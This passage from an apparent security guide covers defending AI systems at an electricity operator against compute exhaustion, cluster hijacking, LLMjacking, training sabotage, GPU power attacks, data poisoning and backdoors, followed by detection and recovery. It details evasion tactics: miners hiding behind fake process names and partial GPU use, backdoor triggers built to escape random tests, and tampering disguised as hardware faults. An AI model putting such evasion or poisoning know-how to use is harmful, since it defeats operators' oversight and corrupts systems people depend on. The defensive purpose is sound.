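A quota should count tokens or processor time, since a limit of ten requests a minute did not stop the attack by Li and colleagues. They tested a scheduler that pauses each request after 1,024 output tokens and moves it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running when one user attacked it, but long legitimate tasks, such as mathematical problems, were often interrupted and took longer. The method was also vulnerable to several attackers at once.

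An attacker can get around per-account quotas by using many accounts. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how much of the key-value cache one person or company can occupy across all their accounts. A service that cannot identify its users may need a single limit on all anonymous traffic. In a test of such a limit against the GateDrain attack, the delay for the slowest honest requests fell from 1.7 seconds to 85 ms, but the share of honest anonymous requests that the cloud server rejected rose from 2.8% to 52.1%.

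Quotas are easier to enforce because the operator's staff all log in. But an engineer working on a complicated fault may use more tokens in an hour than colleagues use in a week, so the duty engineer should have a reserved allowance.

Separate queues keep short requests from waiting behind long ones. Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will take, so the first server can move any request still unfinished after 5 units to a second server. In the earlier example, short requests would wait about 1.3 units, and a 30-unit request would wait about 5 more units at the second server. This is far better than 110 units for everyone, but the second server would be idle 70% of the time.

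If the attacker raised the share of 30-unit requests from 2% to 6%, the wait at the first server would rise to only about 3 units, while the wait at the second would reach about 113. The harm would fall almost entirely on honest users with long questions. Quotas inside the slow queue and priority for users the operator knows can reduce this harm.

If a model does the same amount of computation for every input, an attacker cannot increase its workload. In the earlier example, the operator could turn off the camera model's early exits, which would require about 2.1 times as much computation. Accuracy on legitimate images would not fall, and processing time would be easy to plan for. Some newer detectors avoid non-maximum suppression, which keeps their own computation nearly constant, but Gu and colleagues report that an attacker can still overload tracking software that receives their output.

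This approach suits forecasts and images better than language, because a language model with a fixed token allowance would either use too many tokens on easy questions or have too few for hard ones.

Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to limit the total work of a system under attack. An attacker can stay just below the limit at every step and still overload the system with the combined work. For its assistant, the operator also depends on the vendor's settings. It can ask the vendor whether other customers share the same servers, how much of the memory one customer can occupy, and what happens to a request that reaches a limit. It can also send the same few ordinary questions every hour and record the time to the first token. If that time rises while the operator's own traffic stays the same, the delay is coming from elsewhere in the service.

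## Protecting clusters and training runs from theft, slowdown and silent errors

Criminals can use up an organisation's computing power without a crafted prompt by taking over its machines, or an account that can rent them. Most large models train on clusters, which are groups of computers that software manages as one. Thieves target clusters because the processors are expensive, and saboteurs target them because one faulty machine can delay all the others.

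### Hijacked clusters

Ray is free software that divides AI work among the machines in a cluster. Its developers assumed cluster owners would keep outsiders off the network, so Ray ran any program sent to its job interface without requiring a password. But many owners left the interface open to the internet.

In March 2024 the security company Oligo described ShadowRay, a campaign in which criminals had submitted their own jobs to hundreds of clusters. The earliest trace dated from 5 September 2023. Most of the hijacked clusters were mining cryptocurrency, but the intruders could also have stolen passwords or altered models during training. Oligo valued the machines that might have been affected at almost $1 billion, though the victims' losses were probably far smaller.

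A second campaign was under way in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Some of these were decoys set up to attract attackers, and exposed servers are not necessarily hijacked. But one hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

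The attackers tried to avoid detection. Their program counted the cluster's processors and requested only 60% of them. It also gave its processes the names of ordinary system services. Ray's dashboard showed 0% use of the GPUs while a mining program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of their memory. After the code-hosting site GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, they moved to GitHub. When GitHub closed that account, they opened another within two hours.

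Ray's maintainers dispute that the open interface is a flaw, because their instructions tell users to run Ray only on a protected network. Their position is reasonable for a careful owner, but the number of exposed servers suggests that many owners never read the instructions. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, has since added an option to require a secret token with every request. Saglam promised in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025) that this would become the default, but in August 2026 users still had to switch it on, according to *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026).

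The best defence is to **close the management interface** to everyone outside a small internal network, require the token as well, and scan from the internet to confirm that nothing responds. The main drawback is some inconvenience for engineers who work from home.

An attacker can get past a closed network by getting a machine inside it to pass on commands. Older versions of Ray tried to reject job requests from web browsers, but a web page opened in Firefox or Safari could get around the check. If a developer running Ray on a laptop visited a malicious page, the page could run commands on the laptop. The US agency CISA added this flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. The token blocks this attack because the malicious page cannot read the token.

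### Stolen accounts and million-dollar bills

Attackers can steal computing even from an organisation that has no cluster. Cloud services recognise a customer's programs by a secret string called an API key, and anyone who obtains the key can run models at the customer's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that an attack could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. On 11 July 2024, Sysdig recorded 61,000 illicit requests in three hours. About 95% of the prompts it analysed were for role-playing conversations.

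Thieves using stolen AI access have already run up large bills for companies. Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant published a report on their 2026 cases on 2 November. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), some victims were charged over $100,000 in a day, and some attacks cost $1 million in total. One thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost nearly $1 million. The stolen keys supplied a service that sold unlimited access to AI models for about $60 a month.

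Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that Google's Jamie Collier told journalists his team had seen only a handful of such incidents at the start of the year. The cases come from organisations that Mandiant helped, so they show how large the damage can be but not how often it happens.

Some attackers may aim simply to drive up a victim's charges. The security company CrowdStrike calls this cost harvesting, according to Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. It is hard for outsiders to confirm this motive, because attackers who resell stolen access also run up the victim's bill. In CrowdStrike's main example, from May 2026, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, and many of them seemed to come from the intruder's paying customers.

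Small firms are least able to absorb such losses. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia describes three developers in Mexico who normally paid about $180 a month. They said a stolen key cost them $82,314 in two days. Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their own keys.

A sudden jump from $180 should be easy to spot, but a heavy user can miss even a large theft among its ordinary work. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, attackers used a stolen key for three weeks to consume $600,000 worth of credits belonging to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR often runs very large tests, so the volume did not look strange. It had received the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and at the time it could not set a spending limit on a key.

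**Job-level accounting** would have made this theft much easier to find. Every job gets its own key or label, with a named owner and an expected cost, and a program looks for use that belongs to no job. On a cluster, the program should also compare the scheduler's records with a source that the scheduler does not control. Suppose the scheduler recorded 900 GPU-hours of work in a day, but readings taken directly from the GPUs total 1,000 (illustrative figures). Somebody should find out what used the other 100. This comparison could have exposed the miners that Ray's dashboard missed.

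Most of the work is keeping the labels accurate, and researchers who start dozens of small experiments a day will resent it. Accounting also does not catch a thief who uses the key of a large, legitimate job and stays within its budget. The electricity operator needs only a simple version. Its assistant costs about $2 a day, so a hard limit of $20 a day would cap a three-week theft at $420 (illustrative).

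The thief must not be able to change the limit. Sysdig saw attackers switch on models that the account's owner had left disabled and switch off the detailed log of prompts and answers, though a less detailed log of the calls remained. The keys that the operator's assistant uses every day should therefore not have permission to change limits or logs.

### Why one slow machine delays ten thousand

A hijacked machine also does less of its owner's work, and in a large training run that slows the other machines too. Typically, each processor works through its own share of the examples, then all of them combine their results and update the weights together. No processor can start the next step until the slowest one, called a straggler, has finished.

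Suppose a run uses 10,000 processors and one of them makes every step take 10% longer. The run then completes 1/1.1 = 0.909 times as many steps per hour, a loss of about 9%, which is equivalent to switching off about 900 processors. A saboteur who slows down one processor in this way therefore does hundreds of times more damage than a thief who steals it.

Accidental delays similarly become more frequent as the number of processors grows. If each processor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a delay in any one step, a run with 10 processors has a delay in about 0.1% of its steps. With 10,000 processors, the figure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. These frequent accidental delays make a deliberate one harder to detect.

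The delays from stragglers do not add up. If two processors would each make a training step 10% longer on their own, together they still make it only 10% longer, and replacing one of them changes nothing. An engineer who tests one by replacing it and sees no improvement may wrongly conclude that it was healthy.

**A speed baseline for each machine** helps detect slowdowns. Before a long run, every machine performs the same short calculation, and a program compares the time with that machine's earlier results. If a healthy machine's times vary with a standard deviation of 1%, an alarm set at 3% slower than the baseline will wrongly flag about 14 of 10,000 machines per test (illustrative figures), so a flagged machine should get a second test before anyone replaces it. The test takes minutes, and the larger expense is keeping spare machines that can take over.

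A hostile program could pause during the test and resume afterwards, so engineers should also record which processor finishes last in each step of the training run. If the same processor keeps finishing last, its machine is probably at fault. If the slowest processor changes at random and every machine passes its test, the cause is more likely to be the network or the training software, either of which somebody may have changed on purpose.

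### How extra failures waste saved work

A machine that stops completely can be worse than a slow one, because the whole run usually stops with it and returns to the last checkpoint. Saving checkpoints often limits the lost work, but each save takes time too. Let *C* be the time to save, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the interval between saves. A failure loses half an interval on average, so

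share of time lost ≈ *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when

*T* = √(2*CM*),

a result that John Young published in 1974. With *C* = 5 minutes and *M* = 180 minutes, the best interval is about 42 minutes, and the run loses about 24% of its time. If an attacker halves *M* to 90 minutes by causing extra failures, the best interval falls to 30 minutes and the loss rises to about 33%. If nobody notices and the interval stays at 42 minutes, the loss is about 35%.

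Young's formula is a first-order approximation that works best when *C* and *T* are much smaller than *M*, and it leaves out restart time. A fuller calculation, which assumes failures at random moments and the same intervals between saves, gives losses of about 22% and 30%, again excluding restart time. The attack adds roughly the same loss in both calculations.

A large training run can realistically fail every three hours. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 186 minutes. That is about one interruption per GPU every six years. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour.

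Yet Meta spent more than 90% of the time on productive training, which by Young's formula requires each save to take less than a minute. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. The five-minute save in the example is therefore slow by current standards. With a 30-second save, halving *M* from 180 to 90 minutes would raise the loss only from about 7% to 11%. Developers of large models would want fast saves and restarts even without the threat of sabotage, because they also protect against accidents.

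The attack would also be detectable. To halve *M*, an attacker has to cause about eight failures a day on top of the usual eight. Random variation rarely doubles the count for several days in a row, so a daily total, divided by cause, should reveal the change within a few days. It would not show whether an attacker was responsible, since a bad batch of hardware or a faulty software update can have the same effect.

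### Wrong results without an error message

Silent data corruption introduces errors without stopping the training run. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google found a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. In its first paper on the Gemini models (2023), Google expected such errors to affect training every week or two. Meta attributed six of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions to them, or an average of one every nine days. Operators can count only the errors they find, so the real rate is higher by an unknown amount.

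Training corrects some errors, and averaging across processors dilutes others. When 10,000 processors average their results, a value that is 10% too high on one of them raises the average by only 0.001%. A value 50,000 times too large would raise the average to about six times its correct value, which would probably show up as a jump in the loss. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared faulty machines with healthy ones and found that most disturbances were small. But models trained on the faulty machines could end up with different weights from those trained on healthy ones.

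Engineers expect such errors, and a saboteur could exploit that. After a strange result, they usually replace the machine and return to an earlier checkpoint, which is sensible if the cause was a worn chip. If somebody has tampered with the software, the error will come back on another machine, and engineers may blame that machine too. Nobody has published a confirmed case of this in AI training. Fast16 did something similar to engineering simulations, and the bit-flipping attacks on GPU memory show that an intruder can cause errors that look like hardware faults.

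**Repeating a calculation on other hardware** helps separate the two. The engineers rerun the suspicious step from the same checkpoint, with the same data and software, on a different machine. If the error disappears, the first machine probably caused it. If it appears again, the fault is probably in the software or the data. They should also repeat the step with software freshly installed from a trusted copy, in case both machines carry the same alteration.

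A program can check a training run by repeating 1% of the steps, chosen at random, and comparing the results with the originals. This adds about 1% to the run's computation. In a 100,000-step run, it is almost certain to catch an attacker who corrupts one step in 100. An attacker who corrupts only ten steps has a 90% chance of escaping, although so few errors would have to be large to do lasting harm. The comparison requires software that produces exactly the same result every time. Processors normally add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding slightly, and preventing this can slow training.

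### The ByteDance intern

Someone with permission to use the cluster can interfere with a run without attacking the hardware. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training in a research project. The company had dismissed the intern in August. It said its commercial models and online services were unaffected.

Some social media posts had already claimed that the incident caused tens of millions of dollars in damage and involved more than 8,000 GPUs. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated. Anonymous posts also alleged that the intern had hidden code in model files so that it ran when colleagues loaded them, altered shared training software and stopped jobs at random, while attending the meetings where the team tried to find the cause. ByteDance's statement gave no technical details.

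In November 2024 Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance's internal finding and its claim for damages are stronger evidence than anonymous posts, but neither is a court judgement. The interference is fairly well established, because ByteDance had little reason to invent an embarrassing incident, but the method and the cost remain uncertain.

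The alleged method is still a useful test for a defence plan because every part of it is feasible. Some common model file formats can contain program code as well as weights, and loading such a file runs the code. Each effect also resembles an ordinary research problem, since experiments often fail and new training methods often disappoint.

**Review of changes to training code** makes this kind of sabotage harder. A second person approves every change to shared software, and the cluster runs only the approved version. Settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each step, should go through the same review, because changing one number can ruin a run. Researchers can exchange weights in a format that holds only numbers, and each person should be able to write only to their own files.

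Reviewing every experiment would slow research badly. A team could apply the full rule to shared software and long runs, and let people test ideas in isolated copies. Review fails when the reviewer misses a subtle change or when an administrator can bypass it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore also recommend logs that nobody can alter and insider-threat programmes. For the electricity operator, the rule means the engineer who writes the monthly retraining script should not be able to change and run it alone.

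### Computing jobs that disturb the power supply

A cluster depends on a steady supply of electricity, and the drone strikes in the Gulf showed one way to interrupt it. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, July 2026) describes another way, which needs only rented GPUs. A customer makes many GPUs switch in unison between heavy work and near idleness, thousands of times a second, using only ordinary programs and without breaking into any system.

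The rapid changes in power could do damage in two ways. First, solar panels and batteries feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters that can amplify disturbances at certain frequencies. Second, GPU servers draw the same power whatever the voltage, so when the voltage falls they draw more current, which lowers the voltage further. A fall from 225 to 195 volts, for example, raises the current by about 15%. If the disturbance grows large enough, protective switches disconnect the equipment and the computing stops.

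Ji and colleagues tested parts of this chain on real equipment and simulated the rest:

| Part of the research | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPUs of six types | Measured | Power swings of 103 to 248 watts at up to 6,000 times a second; slower but larger swings when hidden in the training of a small language model |
| About 100 GPUs in a server room | Measured | Power changed by only about 1% when the voltage changed by more than 10% |
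| Test grid of 8 kilowatts with six GPUs | Measured | More distorted current; ripple inside the backup power unit rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the suggested limit |
| Local grid of 1 megawatt with 1,000 GPUs | Simulated | Current distortion of 46.8% and growing oscillations when solar and similar sources supplied 90% of the power |
| European transmission network | Simulated | 81% of demand lost after a disturbance equal to 2% of the load |

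The measurements show that ordinary programs can create fast power swings and that some of the disturbance gets past a server's power supply. The supply absorbed much of the fastest component, but the backup unit turned part of it into slower distortion. No blackout occurred on the test grid.

The simulations are much weaker evidence. All 1,000 GPUs switch at exactly the same moment, which is hard to arrange. For a smooth swing of frequency *f* and random timing errors with a standard deviation of σ, the combined swing shrinks to a share of

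exp(−2π²*f*²σ²).

With σ = 100 microseconds, 45% of the swing remains at 2,000 Hz and less than 1% at 5,000 Hz. Ji and colleagues report a smaller loss, about 20% at 2,000 Hz, for a more abrupt waveform. They suggest using more GPUs to compensate for the loss, but this would take far too many at the highest frequencies.

The printed formula for the simulated GPU load is also puzzling, because it gives a range of −150 to 250 kilowatts and GPUs cannot send power back to the grid. This may be a misprint, but an independent team should repeat the simulation before anyone relies on the 46.8%. The simulated European blackout is even less like an attack by one customer, since 2% of the load on a network of that size is several gigawatts, thousands of times the size of the whole local grid in the other simulation.

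AI training can cause large swings in power demand even without an attacker. Meta noted that during Llama 3 training, tens of thousands of GPUs could start or stop heavy work together and change a data centre's demand by tens of megawatts. Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA have jointly proposed ways to smooth such swings.

**Power limits** reduce the swings whatever their cause. A data centre can cap the power of each GPU and also set a floor, so that a GPU draws some power even when idle. If the demand of 1,000 GPUs swings between 100 and 300 kilowatts (illustrative figures), a cap of 250 and a floor of 200 would cut the swing from 200 to 50 kilowatts. However, the cap slows down heavy work for all users, and the floor wastes electricity. Batteries and capacitors avoid both drawbacks but are expensive. Ji and colleagues recommend energy storage and filters but have not tested how well they stop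 the attack.

Ordinary monitoring would probably miss the attack. A meter has to take more than 4,000 readings a second to record a swing that repeats 2,000 times a second. The rack-level meters in the study took one reading a second, and the standard NVIDIA monitoring tool took 450. Dedicated sensors on the power line detected the attack much better.

The electricity operator has more reason to worry about this as a supplier than as a user of AI. When a large data centre wants to connect to its grid, the operator can use the connection agreement to limit distortion and how fast demand may change, and can install a fast power-quality meter at the connection point. The meter would also record the same disturbance when a legitimate training run causes it by accident, which is far more likely.

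## Detecting a quiet attack and recovering from it

A defence plan also has to cover attackers who get past the protections and do their damage while the service keeps running.

### Why nobody notices

A model's wrong answers often look plausible, and its users may learn the correct answers late or only in some cases. The electricity operator's repair crews discover the camera model's false alarms within days, but a missed crack may stay hidden until the insulator breaks. If an attacker made the model mark fewer defects, the crews would make fewer wasted trips and might report that the model had improved.

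Models also become less accurate without an attack, because the world changes while the weights stay the same. Engineers call this drift. Suppose many households buy heat pumps, and demand now rises by 55 megawatts (MW) for each degree of cold instead of 50 (illustrative figures). At *d* = 8, the model predicts 3,400 MW, 40 MW less than the real demand of 3,440. If demand had not changed but an intruder had lowered the weight from 50 to 45, the model would predict 3,360 MW, also 40 MW less than the real demand, which would be 3,400.

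Rerunning old cases with known answers separates the two. For an evening last winter when *d* was 8 and demand was 3,400 MW, the untouched model still returns 3,400 MW and the altered one returns 3,360 MW. If the output for an old case changes, the model, its software or its hardware has changed.

### How many cases a test needs

Chance hides small falls in accuracy. Suppose the camera model normally classifies 95% of pictures correctly, and the operator wants to notice a fall to 93%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The number of labelled pictures it needs is about

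*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.93 × 0.07)) / (0.95 − 0.93)]² ≈ 820.

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much single results vary, and the denominator is the fall to detect. Detecting a fall to 94% would take about 3,100 pictures.

In a sample of 820 pictures, the operator should expect about 41 errors normally and 57 after the fall in accuracy, and would raise the alarm at 52. If inspectors label 100 new pictures a week (an illustrative figure), they need about eight weeks to complete the sample, during which the model processes some 330,000 pictures. The calculation assumes that the original 95% accuracy is exact. If that figure was estimated from an earlier sample as large as the new one, each sample would need about 1,740 pictures.

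A backdoor that fires on one input in 100,000 is far harder to find. The chance that *n* random tests include at least one such input is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ,

which reaches 95% when *n* is about 300,000. The 820 pictures would have a 0.8% chance of including one. Average accuracy would fall by at most 0.001 percentage points, which no realistic sample could detect.

Even 300,000 is optimistic, because it depends on somebody recognising the wrong answer and on the trigger appearing in random inputs. An attacker who chooses a long random string as the trigger can be fairly sure that it will never appear in them.

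An operator who monitors averages finds sabotage but can miss subversion. To counter subversion, the operator has to examine individual decisions, starting with those where a wrong answer would most help an attacker, and limit what the model can do by itself.

### What to watch for each target

| Target | What to record | What should raise an alarm | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Every change to training records, manuals and saved notes, with its author | Somebody edits a meter reading from last winter, which has no reason to change | False data that arrives by the normal route |
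| Accuracy | Answers to fixed test cases | Any changed answer when nobody has updated the model | A trigger that the cases do not contain |
| Accuracy | Differences from an independent method | One large difference, or small ones in the same direction for weeks | Errors that both methods share |
| Computing capacity | Tokens, processor time and tool calls for each request | A rise in the number of very expensive requests | Requests that stay just below the alarm level |

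The 820-case calculation applies to new pictures. If the answer for even one of the fixed test pictures changes, the operator should find out why. A language model's wording can vary between runs, so the operator should ask the assistant each test question several times and have an engineer compare the content of the answers. The operator should also keep the questions secret, because an attacker who knows them can prepare a model that passes.

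An average can also hide an attack on computing capacity. Suppose one question in 200 makes the assistant write 40 times its usual amount (illustrative figures). The monthly bill rises by about 20%, which could pass for a busy month. The median and 99th percentile of answer length stay the same, because the attack affects only 0.5% of questions. But the number of answers more than ten times the median length rises from almost none to about 100 in 20,000.

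### A second method that can disagree

The operator can check its forecast against a much simpler one, made by a program that averages the demand on past evenings with a similar temperature. The program takes past demand from the output of the power stations and the temperature from the substation thermometers, and it runs on a separate computer with different software.

These separations matter because anything the two methods share can make both wrong in the same way. If both read the same false weather feed, both predict too little demand. If both use the same software, one attack can corrupt both results. Fast16 spread between machines so that a second machine would confirm the first one's false result. If both methods run on one server, an intruder who can write to its memory can change both answers.

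Suppose, for illustration, that each method is badly wrong on 1% of days. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 27 years. If a shared component makes both wrong on 0.5% of days, they will be wrong together nearly twice a year, however good the rest of each method is.

The second method need not be as accurate as the first. If the difference between the two forecasts normally has a standard deviation of 60 MW, the operator could set an alarm at 180 MW and expect about one false alarm a year. In the earlier example, falsified meter records made the forecast 80 MW too low on a cold evening, which is below this limit. But the average difference over nine similar evenings has a standard deviation of only 60/√9 = 20 MW, if the differences are independent from one evening to the next. A lasting shift of 80 MW is four times that, so the operator should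 also track the average.

A second language model is a poor check on the first if both read the same documents, because a false manual can mislead them both.

### Telling an attack from drift, a software error and a hardware fault

When an alarm goes off, engineers can narrow down the cause in four steps:

1. They save the inputs, answers and logs and a copy of the server's memory. They then run the same inputs through approved copies of the model and software on a separate machine. If the error disappears, they go to step 2. If it remains, they skip to step 3.
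2. They install the approved copies on the suspect machine and repeat the test. An error that stays with this one machine, especially one that comes and goes, favours a **hardware fault**. If the error disappears, they compare the saved files and memory with the approved versions. A difference that matches a recorded update favours a **software error**, while a difference that nobody can explain favours an **attack**.
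3. They check the inputs against an independent source. One sensor stuck at a single value has probably failed. False readings that agree with one another, or that appear only when a wrong decision would be expensive, favour an attack.
4. If the inputs are true, they try earlier versions of the software and the weights. If the error began with a software release and vanishes under the previous one, the release is probably at fault. If older weights handle recent cases better than the current ones, the engineers should examine the records added before the last retraining, and who added them. If every version does well on old cases and badly on recent ones, and the error has grown gradually, the pattern favours **drift**.

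An attacker can imitate most of these signs. Falsifying meter readings a little more each month produces something like drift, and flipping bits in graphics memory can look like a worn chip. Two causes can also occur together. Engineers therefore have to judge which cause is most likely, and they should write down what evidence would change their minds.

Defenders also need a standard for calling something an attack. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives a useful one, although it was written for authorised test attacks. A finding needs a feasible route for the attacker, stated assumptions about what the attacker can do, observed behaviour, and harm to one of the system's objectives, because not every model error is evidence of an attacker's success. Since a model's answers can vary, the evidence may be a success rate over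 many attempts instead of one clear chain of events.

In a real incident, investigators often find the attack route last. The operator should use this standard when deciding what to report about the cause, but should contain the damage without waiting for an answer.

### A false report about a ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, as Lillis and Cohen revealed for CNN in September (*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

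The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely and found the mistake.

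The analyst had also used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable. The report made the claim look more trustworthy without checking it, because it was based on the first AI answer.

This case has no known attacker, and Scripps News cites it as an example of unreliable AI without suggesting tampering. A source told CNN that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence services, which also suggests an ordinary mistake. CNN's account relies on four unnamed people, and neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used.

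The report would have looked much the same if somebody had planted a false manifest. To tell a mistake from an attack, investigators would need the original question, the documents and the exact version of the model, so that they could repeat the question many times. If the chatbot often makes this mistake with documents known to be genuine, the mistake can be explained without an attacker. If it appears only when one particular document is present, they should find out where that document came from.

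The officials could stop the operation before settling this because they only needed to go back to the evidence behind the report. The Indian Express adds that there is no single set of rules for how US military and intelligence staff use AI, and that some officials see growing pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. Both make it less likely that someone will check the evidence in time.

### Recovery in six steps

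General guidance on computer incidents from the US standards institute NIST puts containment first, then removal of the cause and recovery, and ends with a review. But Thapa and colleagues find that existing frameworks give infrastructure operators limited help with models that a vendor controls and services that cannot stop. They call for incident plans written specifically for AI, and they treat the time from detection to containment as one measure of readiness. A plan for the electricity operator could have these steps:

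1. **Limit the system's authority.** The forecast becomes advice that a person must confirm, and the assistant loses its tools and can no longer save notes. This comes first because it takes minutes, is easy to reverse and does not depend on knowing the cause. The plan should name a person on every shift who may do it without asking a manager.
2. **Switch to the fallback.** The control room schedules generation from similar past days and keeps a larger reserve. Engineers use the printed procedures. For the cameras, three inspectors who each look at 1,000 pictures a day would get through 15,000 of the week's 40,000 (illustrative figures), so they should start with the lines that serve the most customers.
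3. **Preserve the evidence.** Engineers copy the server's memory before anyone restarts it, then the weights, the retrieval store and the logs. They also stop the automatic deletion of old logs. For the assistant, the vendor holds most of the evidence, so the contract should oblige it to keep and share the records.
4. **Find the last trusted data and weights.** If a test reveals the fault, engineers can find the first faulty version among 12 monthly ones in four tests, by starting in the middle and discarding half each time. If no test reveals it, they have to go by dates. Suppose an intruder added false records on 10 March and the operator retrained on 1 April. The April weights file is exactly as the engineers approved it, but it learned from the false records. The last trusted weights are those from before 10 March.
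5. **Restore or retrain.** Before either, the operator closes the route that the attacker used, or the attacker can simply repeat the attack. Restoring old weights is quick but may bring back a model that is out of date. Retraining takes longer and needs clean data. In both cases, the new model should run alongside the fallback for a while before it regains any authority.
6. **Review the decisions made in the meantime.** If the camera model was unreliable for 12 weeks, it processed about 480,000 suspect pictures. Inspectors should first review insulators that the model passed as sound on the most important lines. The operator also has to warn anyone who received the false results, and remove any of them that it later used as training data.

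The last step of recovery, reviewing the work that relied on the compromised model, can be the largest. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028 on an AI system that writes most new American software. The developer discovers after nine months that somebody has subverted the model. Nobody can then distinguish safe code from unsafe, so companies have to rewrite all of it. An operator would face the same problem on a small scale if it kept no record of which decisions relied on which version of a model. With such a record, it can limit the review to the affected weeks.

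The operator should also rehearse the plan. In June 2024 the US cyber security agency CISA held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with other agencies and technology companies. Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through an invented incident to find out who would have to do what. A useful rehearsal for the operator would include an incident during a night shift and a vendor who cannot be reached by phone.

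### Why poison is hard to remove from a trained model

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for other ways to remove the effect of particular training examples. They call this machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term should apply only when the result is about the same as a model retrained without those examples. Many methods only make the model stop giving certain answers, and the unwanted knowledge can return after somebody rewords the question or trains the model a little more.

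The difference between removal and suppression matters especially after poisoning, because ordinary tests miss a backdoor even when nothing has suppressed it. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concludes that unlearning methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on a small image model and found that success varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the model's general accuracy with 2,500 poisoned examples but not with 5,000.

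The *MUBox* tests assumed that the owner had already identified the poisoned examples. An investigation usually finds only some of them, and *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that even retraining can then fail, because the remaining examples teach the new model the same backdoor. If an attacker planted 1,500 documents and investigators removed 80% of them, 300 would remain, and in the experiments by Souly and colleagues 250 were enough to create a backdoor. A provenance record that identifies everything from one dishonest source is therefore more useful than a filter that catches most of it.

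In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tried to remove backdoors from language models without knowing the triggers. They planted four kinds of backdoor, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. But backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

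Training on clean text alone did not weaken any of the backdoors, but it lasted only 20 steps, so this result does not contradict the slow weakening that Souly and colleagues saw.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) turns this side effect into a procedure. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. The paper reports 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B running as an agent with software tools.

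In the first stage, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In some of the other cases, the original trigger set off the defender's backdoor instead. After the second stage, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, the first stage erased only about 36% of them. Inspecting one model's internal computation still revealed traces of the original trigger after the model's behaviour had returned to normal.

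These results are much more encouraging than those of Pawelczyk et al., but they concern modestly sized models and backdoors that the researchers planted themselves, so they knew every trigger and could measure what survived. An operator who suspects an unknown backdoor cannot measure this, and would need at least the 300,000 random tests calculated earlier to have a good chance of seeing a rare one.

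The procedure is therefore a last resort for a model that has no clean earlier version, and the operator should still limit what a model treated this way is allowed to do. The operator has better options for its own systems. It can retrain the forecasting model in minutes once the meter records are clean. If it still trusts the supplier's original file for the cameras, it can fine-tune that file again on photographs whose labels its engineers have checked. Only the vendor can restore the assistant, so the engineers have to work from the manuals until it does.

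## Turning the threats into a defence plan

Few organisations can afford every defence against these attacks, so most have to prioritise. A planner can start by listing the decisions that depend on AI, tracing what each one relies on, and estimating the harm from a wrong or late answer. The planner can then rank the risks, choose controls, test them, and set review dates.

### List the decisions

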